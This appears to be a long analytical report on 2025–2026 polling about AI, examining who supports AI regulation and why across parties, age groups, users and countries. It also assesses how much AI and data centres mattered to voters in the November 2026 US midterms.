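Annenberg's spring survey makes it possible to estimate how much of the support comes from pessimists. Multiplying each group's share of the population by the proportion of its members who said "too little" gives the number of percentage points that group adds to the total.

| Expected impact of AI on the country | Share of adults | Said the government had done too little | Contribution to the 65% |
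|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 18 points |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 18 points |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 3 points |
| Somewhat negative, somewhat positive or not sure | 39% | about two-thirds | 26 points |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. The most pessimistic people were much more likely than any other group to want the government to do more, but they accounted for only 18 of the 65 points. People who expected equal amounts of good and harm also accounted for 18, because there are more of them.

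Another 20% of adults expected a somewhat negative impact. If between 57% and 83% of them said "too little", they would account for 11 to 17 of the 65 points. Together, both groups of pessimists would then account for 30 to 35 points, or about half.

Suppose that the most pessimistic group had answered like the people who expected an even balance. Support would fall by the group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between the two groups:

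0.22 × (83 − 57) = 5.7 points

That would lower support from 65% to about 59%. If somewhat pessimistic people did the same, support would fall by at most another 5 points, and a majority would still be in favor.

A more demanding test assumes that all the pessimists answered like the most optimistic people, 43% of whom said "too little". By the same method, support would fall to between 48% and 54%. This estimate is rougher, because only about 90 of the 1,330 respondents expected a very positive impact, and the margin of error for a group that small is at least 10 points. Another 53% of these optimists said the government was doing about the right amount, so only about 4% could have said it was doing too much.

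These calculations assume that people who stopped worrying would answer as unworried people do now. The calculations would be wrong if, for example, worried people also trust the government less and would still want stricter rules if they stopped worrying.

Whether most support for regulation comes from worried people also depends on what counts as worried. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 59% must have been in both groups, so at least two-thirds of the supporters were at least somewhat concerned. But only 38% of respondents were very concerned, so they made up at most 44% of the supporters.

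Regulation can appeal to people who are not especially pessimistic about AI, including many who use it often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who hadn't used it. Only 29% of the frequent users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. At least 34% of frequent users must therefore have wanted more regulation without expecting a negative impact, and they made up more than half of the frequent users who wanted more regulation.

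### Distrust, jobs and a general liking for rules

If about half of the support for regulation comes from people who do not expect AI to harm the country, they must have another reason for supporting it. Distrust of AI companies is a plausible one. In the 2023 American survey, people who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.41) and bans (−0.26).

Most of that link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk and other kinds of trust. One standard deviation less trust in the companies was then associated with 0.14 more support for a slowdown and had no clear association with support for bans. Distrust may still matter indirectly, because someone who thinks that companies put profit before safety has a reason to think AI is dangerous. Distrust may therefore lead to concern, and concern to support for bans.

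Across the seven countries, trust in technology firms had almost no correlation with support for regulation (0.04). Even people who trusted the firms had a slight preference for rules from government authorities over rules from the firms. Distrust may explain why some people want tough measures, but many people who trust the firms still want regulation.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government are more likely to support restrictions, but this link appears only when trust in AI and in the companies that make it is held constant. In the unadjusted data, people who said they trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI and its makers, and those kinds of trust go with lower support.

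Fear for one's own job explains support for regulation poorly. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Only 8% of people aged 65 and over were worried, mostly because few of them were working. Yet 73% of the older group said that the government had done too little, compared with 57% of the younger group. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found no link between a person's occupation and support for regulation.

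People may worry about other people's jobs instead. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll in which almost three-quarters of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, 61% on children's safety online and 69% on personal privacy. A retired person who fears neither unemployment nor extinction could therefore still want regulation to protect children or privacy.

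A general liking for rules is probably not the main reason people support regulating AI. If it were, support should be much higher on the political left, where people tend to favour government intervention. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no correlation between ideology and support for regulating AI (0.02). In the German network, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements. That gap is larger than the one between the most and least fearful Germans, but large majorities on both sides wanted them. American voters in the Demand Progress poll were evenly divided on regulating business in general but strongly favoured more regulation of AI.

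It is more plausible that people favour rules for powerful technologies in particular. In the conjoint experiment, respondents rated every type of proposal above the middle of the scale on average. Even the least popular type, in which technology firms would regulate themselves nationally to promote innovation, scored about 4.5 out of 7. Some respondents may simply tend to give favourable ratings, which could explain part of this result. But people with more education and those who knew more about AI also supported regulation more, which suggests that many respondents consider rules a normal part of introducing a new technology.

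In YouGov's March 2026 comparison of industries, the share of respondents who wanted more regulation was 14 points higher for AI than for pharmaceuticals. Fear of AI could help explain the difference, since few people expect pharmaceuticals to end humanity. It could also be partly because drug companies already have to test their products before selling them.

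## Which groups and countries are more worried, and which are less

In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. The parties were much further apart on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. Annenberg asked the same 1,320 adults both questions in its survey.

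| Group | Number interviewed | Expect a negative impact on the country | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 643 | 41% | 80% |
| Independents | 157 | 46% | 61% |
| Republicans | 515 | 36% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 213 | 47% | 74% |
| Aged 30–49 | 521 | 42% | 64% |
| Aged 50–64 | 292 | 40% | 67% |
| Aged 65 and over | 289 | 30% | 70% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 253 | 54% | 71% |
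| Used it once, twice or a few times | 583 | 40% | 70% |
| Used it many times or almost every day | 483 | 29% | 63% |

The groups most worried about AI are not always the most likely to want it regulated. People aged 65 and over were the least pessimistic age group by 10 points, but they were nearly as likely as people under 30 to say the government had done too little. Non-users were 25 points more likely than frequent users to expect a negative impact, but only 8 points more likely to want the government to do more.

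Some of these groups are small. Given Annenberg's reported weighting, the margin of error is about 5 points for Democrats, 6 for Republicans, 9 for people under 30 and 10 for independents. The margin is wider for a gap between two groups, at 7 to 8 points for the two parties and about 11 for the youngest and oldest adults. Chance could therefore explain the 5-point party gap in pessimism, but not the 22-point gap on regulation.

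### Party

Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in AP-NORC's poll of late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast. But in a Vanderbilt University poll that February, Republicans seemed slightly keener on regulation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. The table compares these results with others from 2026. A plus sign means that the Democratic figure was higher.

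| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | February | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Annenberg | February–March | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| YouGov | May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| Annenberg | June–July | Expect a negative impact on the country | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| YouGov | September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
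| AP-NORC | September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Navigator | October | More anxious than hopeful | 46% | 34% | +12 |
| Navigator | October | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | +13 |

Vanderbilt's result is weak evidence that Republicans were ever keener than Democrats. If each party made up about 40% of the 1,032 adults interviewed, the margin of error for the gap between them would be nearly 8 points, so the parties could have been equally keen, or Democrats slightly keener.

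Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole contrast between Vanderbilt and Annenberg. Nor can timing, because Annenberg was interviewing people in the same weeks as Vanderbilt. The difference between their questions probably matters more. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, when a Republican was president. In its spring survey, 38% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said the government had done about the right amount. A Republican who favours regulating AI and also thinks President Trump has handled it well would count as a supporter of regulation in Vanderbilt's poll but not in Annenberg's. Navigator asked whether people wanted more or less regulation, without asking about the government's record, and its 13-point gap falls between the other two.

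Timing may have mattered more for the question about pace. YouGov (2026) asked it in May and AP-NORC in September. The Democratic share hardly differed between the two polls, but the Republican share was 14 points lower in September. A difference in polling methods alone would probably have affected both parties' answers. Some Republicans may have come to think that a slowdown would help China. Trump makes the same argument against slowing data centre construction, according to Claims Journal. In mid-September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping a lead over other countries.

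The party gap also depends on the type of harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for the environment (58% to 37%) and 16 points more likely to expect it to be bad for jobs (66% to 50%). The gap was 9 points on personal privacy, where large majorities of both parties expected harm. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but that they disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. AI will therefore look like a much more partisan issue in a poll mainly about energy use than in one about control.

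### Whether the parties have drawn apart

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023. Mahoning Matters, citing Pew's surveys, reported that 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life that year. The national figure was 52%, so the Republican share must have been well above the Democratic one. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

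Since then, Democrats have become the more worried party on several measures. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, they were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to say so. A Fox News poll found that concern about AI had risen since 2023 among voters of all kinds, with some of the biggest rises among Democrats and liberals.

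Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their views of AI companies. The two parties had similar views of them in the 2024 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, but two years later Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them, according to the Washington Times (2026). That description is probably too strong, because 35% of Democrats in the same survey said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

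In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, according to Tech Brew (2025). Republicans used to have less confidence than Democrats in the government on AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The change of president is a likely cause of this reversal, since many people seem to be judging whoever is in office. They may also be following their own party's politicians, as the two parties now disagree more openly about how fast AI should develop.

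AI still divides Americans less than many other issues do. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization" striking when the Annenberg Public Policy Center published its spring results. His description is fair for expectations of how AI will affect the country, on which the parties were 7 points apart in spring and 5 in summer, but it fits the September polls on risk and pace less well.

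### Age

In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 60% of people under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But older people were more worried about AI in daily life. In Pew's survey that summer, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42% of those under 30.

One reason for the contrast is that young people were more worried about extinction in general. YouGov found that 62% of people under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29% of the oldest group. Similarly, 30% of the young thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest. The age gaps on climate change, asteroids and alien invasion were about as large as the gap on AI. The young and old gave similar answers only on nuclear weapons and world war. The 30-point gap in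 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how the generations saw AI in particular.

Young people have since become more worried about AI in daily life as well. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported Pew's results for each year since 2021.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
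| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest adults shrank from 19 points in 2023 to 4 in 2026. The national figure was 52% in both years because a rise among people under 50 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64.

On other questions, young people are now the most pessimistic group. In Annenberg's summer survey, they were 17 points more likely than the oldest adults to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, and 32 points more likely to expect it to harm the environment (67% to 35%). In Gallup's 2026 survey, as reported by Semafor, nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Worry about jobs is part of the reason. According to McClain and Park, the share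 of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among those aged 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%.

None of these questions was about extinction, so the answers can't show whether young people are still twice as likely to fear it. The answers do suggest that young people remain more worried about AI's long-term effects, but by a smaller margin than in 2023.

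Age makes little difference to support for regulation in the United States. In Vanderbilt's February poll, 56% of people under 30 and 58% of those aged 65 and over favoured it. In both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say the government had done too little; 57% of them said so in spring and 64% in summer.

### People who use AI

In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were afraid of extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. By 2026, frequent users were the less worried group on most questions. In Navigator's October poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used it. In the March poll in YouGov (2026), 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared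 with 47% of all adults.

Frequent users may have changed their minds, but the 2023 question was also different, because it was about extinction rather than AI in general. Someone who uses AI every day may find it helpful and also be impressed enough to fear what later systems could do. A late-2024 result reported by MarketingProfs fits this explanation, with 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults.

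The people in each group have probably changed as well. Frequent users in April 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, were early adopters and probably younger than average, which would have raised their fear of extinction. In the summer of 2026, only 21% of adults told Annenberg they had not used AI in the past month. Some of these non-users presumably avoid AI because they dislike it, so their pessimism doesn't show that using it would reassure them.

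Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that most adults under 30 use chatbots, but this age group is also the most sceptical about AI's future. This suggests that familiarity alone does not make people comfortable with AI.

In 2023, frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, despite their enthusiasm for AI. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

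### Sex, education, income and race

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 45% of women and 34% of men were more anxious than hopeful, a gap of 11 points. The gap in hope was slightly larger, with 35% of men and 21% of women more hopeful than anxious. Among parents, 46% of mothers and 29% of fathers were anxious, a gap of 17 points, but its exact size is uncertain because mothers and fathers are each a small part of a national sample.

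The gender gap may explain a little of the party gap. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks down its June poll of likely voters by group, 64% of the Democrats were women, compared with 47% of the Republicans. If women are 11 points more likely than men to be anxious whatever their party, the larger share of women among Democrats would make Democrats about 2 points more likely than Republicans to be anxious (0.17 × 11). Most of the 12-point party gap Navigator found must have other causes.

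Women are more worried about AI than men, but they don't seem to support regulation more. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between men and women on whether AI requires regulation, after controlling for other traits. They combined data from seven countries, so they could have missed a gap in the United States alone.

The link between education and worry about AI is less clear. In Navigator's poll, college-educated women were more anxious than women as a whole (51% to 45%), but Fox News found some of the biggest rises in concern among women and among voters without a degree. Both results can be true, because concern can rise quickly in a group that starts at a low level. Support for regulation, however, increased with both education and income across the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied.

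Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job were less inclined than everyone else to put safety ahead of innovation, and more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. These respondents may expect to gain more from new technology, or trust public officials more.

People who feel financially insecure tend to worry more about AI, although feeling insecure is not the same as having a low income. In Navigator's poll, 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or negative about the American economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who were confident about either. Some people are probably gloomy about most things, and Democrats who blame a Republican president for the economy would also tend to fall in the first group.

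Differences by race are the hardest to measure. AIPI's sample of 1,007 voters included 702 white and 185 Black respondents, but only 55 Hispanic respondents and 65 who were Asian or of another race. For a group of 55, the margin of error is about 13 points before weighting and roughly 18 after it. If 60% of the Hispanic respondents supported a policy, true support could plausibly be from 42% to 78%. Results for Hispanic voters from a poll of this size are nearly useless, and pollsters would need to interview several hundred more of them to learn much.

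### The unworried and the opponents of regulation

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, a quarter of American adults said they were not so concerned (14%) or not concerned at all (11%) that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer opposed independent safety standards (9%) or thought guardrails unimportant (7%). More than two-fifths of the unconcerned, or at least 11% of all adults, must still have supported the standards.

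The share of people who oppose regulating AI depends heavily on the question. In Navigator's October poll, 12% wanted less regulation, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 8% said the government had done too much. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 26% of likely voters in September thought the government should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, while 64% thought it needed to regulate AI. Rasmussen asked people to choose a principle and offered no middle position, such as keeping the current rules, so many of the 26% may be content with things as they are and not want to repeal anything.

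Frequent users of AI are more optimistic about it than non-users, and Republicans are more optimistic than Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 18% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The share was 29% among frequent users and 9% among non-users, and 22% among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. Frequent users were about a third of adults but more than half of the optimists. Navigator's results suggest that men and people who feel economically secure are also more hopeful than average.

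In Annenberg's summer survey, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done *too much*, so this small group was not mainly conservatives who dislike regulation. Thirteen percent of non-users gave this answer, compared with 6% of frequent users, so the group was not mainly enthusiasts either. The gap between non-users and frequent users was similar in spring. Some non-users may distrust anything the government does about AI, including promoting it. Others may have misunderstood the question, which is a greater problem when so few people choose an answer. Republicans and frequent users who did not want more regulation mostly said the government had done about the right amount.

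The pollsters didn't ask unworried respondents why they weren't worried, so their reasons have to be inferred from other answers. One is competition with China. In the Politico poll that Goddard described, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity. Another is the expected benefit to medicine. In Annenberg's spring survey, 72% of frequent users expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

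Other people may be unconcerned about AI mainly because they worry little about distant catastrophes, rather than because they think AI is safe. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 17% of Americans were not even somewhat concerned about any of the nine possible causes of extinction, including nuclear war. They made up nearly a third of those who were not concerned about AI.

### Local officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the party gap from 32 points to 16.

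By 2023 the officials supported regulation about as much as the public did. In a Rethink Priorities survey that April, 70% of Americans favoured a federal agency for AI, though that is a more specific proposal than regulation in general.

The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one. They may have been less worried than the public about jobs, since 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, while 73% of Americans in an early 2023 Monmouth poll said thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about different places and periods.

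Like the public in 2026, officials of the two parties disagreed more about policy than about AI's effects. They expected similar risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy the researchers listed. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of all officials thought would be beneficial, and 72% thought the same of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Just over half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

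Hatz and colleagues took the rise in Republican support as a sign that partisan differences might be shrinking. But their second survey predates Trump's return to office, and the public's views have since moved the other way on several questions. They also cite research suggesting that people adopt the views of their own party's politicians on divisive issues, so Republican officials' current views could matter a good deal.

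### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Concern about its growing use in daily life was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Britain seems closer to the United States than to the more optimistic countries. In the 2026 King's College London survey, twice as many people agreed that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies as agreed that AI is positive for humanity.

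Lower concern does not always mean lower support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey is the best recent evidence because at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries answered the same questions. The table shows how much they agreed that AI requires regulation and which kinds of proposal they chose in the experiment.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
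|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Among the highest | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | Among the highest | Strong preference | Government | International |
| United States | Among the highest | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Middling | Strong preference | Government | International |
| Brazil | Middling | Weaker preference | Technology firms, slightly | International |
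| South Africa | Among the lowest | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
| India | Among the lowest | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |

Even in India and South Africa, the average respondent leaned towards agreeing that AI requires regulation. A result described as "no clear preference" can still be consistent with a weak preference. Chinese respondents, for example, chose safety slightly more often than innovation. If they had no real preference, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

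People in China and India are more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries. Dreksler and colleagues also found this in their review of earlier research. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India want growth driven by technology, because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. This is plausible, since people whose living standards have risen quickly alongside new technology have more reason to expect the next technology to help, while people in rich countries may feel they have more to lose.

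That explanation accounts for concern better than it accounts for support for regulation. People in China and India are similarly optimistic, but the two countries are at opposite ends of the table in support for regulation. Many people in China may see firm government control as part of making AI succeed, so they can support regulation without fearing AI. Some may also hesitate to criticise technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. Neither possibility explains the results in India, where people were less sure that AI requires regulation and had no clear preference for the government over companies to write the rules.

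Some of the other results fit countries' positions in the AI industry. The United States and China lead the industry, and they were the only two countries where the public did not prefer international rules. In Brazil and South Africa, which are less central to the industry, people were more open to letting companies write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to weaker confidence that the state can manage complex technology. With only seven countries, though, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

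Translation makes all these comparisons less reliable. "Regulation" can suggest ordinary state management in one language and legal limits on companies in another, and a word for "concerned" can be closer to "interested" or to "afraid". People in some countries are also more likely to agree with statements or to choose the ends of a scale, which would affect average support for the claim that AI "requires regulation". These habits affect the experiment less, because respondents had to choose one of two proposals and could not agree with both.

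Another difficulty is that Lundgren and Tallberg drew their respondents from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Most adults in the United States or Germany could in principle join such a panel, but in India or South Africa panels miss many rural and poorer people who are rarely online. A quota for people with little schooling can be filled there only with those who have internet access, and they probably know more about AI than their neighbours. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, so online surveys may well exaggerate how hopeful Indians are as a whole.

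## How much the issue matters to voters

Campaigners often use polls on AI to argue that most people want it regulated, hold that view firmly and care enough to vote on it, so politicians who ignore them will lose votes at the next election. Toscano and Stone (2026) reached this kind of conclusion in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a January survey report for the Institute for Family Studies, writing that politicians who favour speeding up AI "will likely pay electoral costs, perhaps sooner rather than later".

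Polls leave little doubt that most Americans want more regulation of AI. They are weaker evidence of how firmly people hold that view or whether it affects their votes, because a person can tell a pollster that AI needs stricter rules but rarely think about the issue. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress, made it possible to compare what people had told pollsters with how they voted.

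### Urgent, important and most important

The share of people who say AI matters depends on whether a poll asks about AI by itself or makes them weigh it against other priorities. In May 2026, Fox News asked about it by itself. Of 1,002 registered voters, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to call it urgent (84% to 69%), although young adults are more pessimistic on several questions about AI's effects.

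Some polls measure how important people consider AI relative to other issues. In a 2023 Fox News poll, AI ranked 13th of 16 concerns. Navigator Research has since asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). People are more likely to include a secondary issue when they can pick five. When *The Argument* let voters name only two issues in the early summer, 6% named AI.

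AI is even less likely to rank high when people must think of it themselves. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Britons were less likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction in their own words than to pick it from a list, and the same may be true of political priorities. Concern about AI can also go unrecorded in open questions, because someone angry about a nearby data centre might answer "electricity bills".

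Whether an issue affects someone's vote is the most demanding test of how much it matters to them, but the results depend heavily on the question's wording. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment that the pollster TrueDot.ai ran on 1,952 registered voters in late October 2026. TrueDot.ai asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote.

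Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between two groups of this size, or slightly more after weighting, so the wording clearly caused most of the 24-point difference. Lundry's explanation is that people will say an issue mattered somewhat if asked how much it mattered, but many will say it didn't matter if given that option. That seems right, though 33% isn't necessarily the true figure, since some people for whom data centres were a minor reason may have said no.

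| What voters said in 2026 | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% | Fox News, May |
| Candidates' positions on data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% | TrueDot, October |
| Those positions influenced my vote (after a yes-or-no question) | 33% | TrueDot, October |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | Navigator, October |
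| AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | *The Argument*, May–June |
| Data centres are the most important issue in my vote | 3% | TrueDot, October |

These questions cover different subjects, which may explain part of the fall from 77% to 3%. But the three TrueDot results are all about data centres and come from one survey. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in a low figure, but an NBC News poll in October also found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

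### Saying that AI would change a vote

Toscano and Stone asked more directly about punishing candidates. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, using a national sample and larger samples from Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. They told each respondent that either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that would supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

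Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among Republican-leaning voters. In the 16 states where he had done worst, however, Republican-leaning voters favoured Republican candidates who supported such limits. This result is in tension with Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position wins votes for a politician. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral on state regulation and power plants.

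The researchers assigned the candidate's party and policy at random, so the experiment is good evidence of which policies voters prefer. It is much weaker evidence of how many would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone themselves advised taking such answers "with a grain of salt".

One reason is that respondents had only the candidate's party and a single policy to go on. In a real election they would also know the candidate's views on prices, abortion and immigration, and many would never hear about his or her position on AI. Another is that answering "less likely" is an easy way to express disapproval, even for people who would never have supported the candidate.

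Suppose 45 of every 100 voters always vote Republican, 45 always vote Democratic and 10 are undecided. If 40 say a policy makes them less likely to support the Republican, but 30 of them are loyal Democrats and 7 are loyal Republicans, the policy could lose the candidate at most 3 votes. A headline saying that 40% of voters would punish the candidate would match their answers but greatly overstate the policy's effect on the election.

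According to Lundry, 62% of Republicans in the CBS News exit poll in November 2026 opposed having a data centre in their community. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that Republicans who opposed them still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### What voters said on election day

In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's article treated this as evidence of a "data center election", although more voters called government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) crucial or major factors. The five shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

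The AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, found that about one in four called AI data centres crucial. That is close to NBC's 23%, despite headlines that suggest a larger gap between the two polls. When the AP asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026), leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

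It is even harder to tell from these results how much voters care about regulating AI developers, because NBC asked about AI and data centres together. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Many people who called "AI and data centres" a major factor may therefore have been thinking about their bills rather than safety tests for new models.

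Reason argues that this makes data centres more important, because anger about them feeds a wider anger about prices. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges how much data centres mattered by the 3% alone. But it doesn't support the argument that voters will punish politicians for failing to regulate AI developers, since a law on model safety wouldn't lower electricity bills.

### Votes on data centres

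Local ballots are the clearest evidence that people act on their views. Voters in ten states decided 47 measures about data centres on the same day. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions to rezone land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

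These votes show that people will vote against nearby data centres, not just tell pollsters they oppose them. But the places that voted were not typical. Wilmington's measures were on the ballot because residents gathered enough signatures, which is much easier where opposition is already strong. A local measure also lets people oppose a data centre without giving up anything else they care about, since a Republican, for example, can vote against the data centre and still vote for the Republican candidate.

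Voters were less united when the question was less concrete. The restrictive side averaged 81% on ten advisory questions about whether people wanted data centres, but 51% on five measures that only set procedures and didn't mention data centres. A Stockton University poll found a similar pattern among New Jersey voters, who split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, though 65% opposed one in their own town. Laws on AI developers are more like the procedural measures, because few voters will ever see a safety test or an audit.

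### Candidates and AI money

Some candidates campaigned against data centres and won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals for new data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

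It is hard to tell how much the issue contributed, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported from the AP Voter Poll that most voters seemed exasperated with Trump. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a local data centre voted for Brown. But Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres (87% to 62% nationally), so Brown would probably have led among opponents even if the issue hadn't changed any votes.

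Advertising data point the other way. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason, perhaps because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres and left Democrats with little to attack. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more likely to raise the issue, in which case the advertisements reflected a hard race rather than causing a poor result.

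Still, an issue that changes few people's votes can decide a close race. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so if 2.5% of Ohio's voters had switched to Brown because of data centres, they would account for his entire five-point lead. A question about "factors" can't distinguish those voters from lifelong Democrats, who can also truthfully call data centres a major factor.

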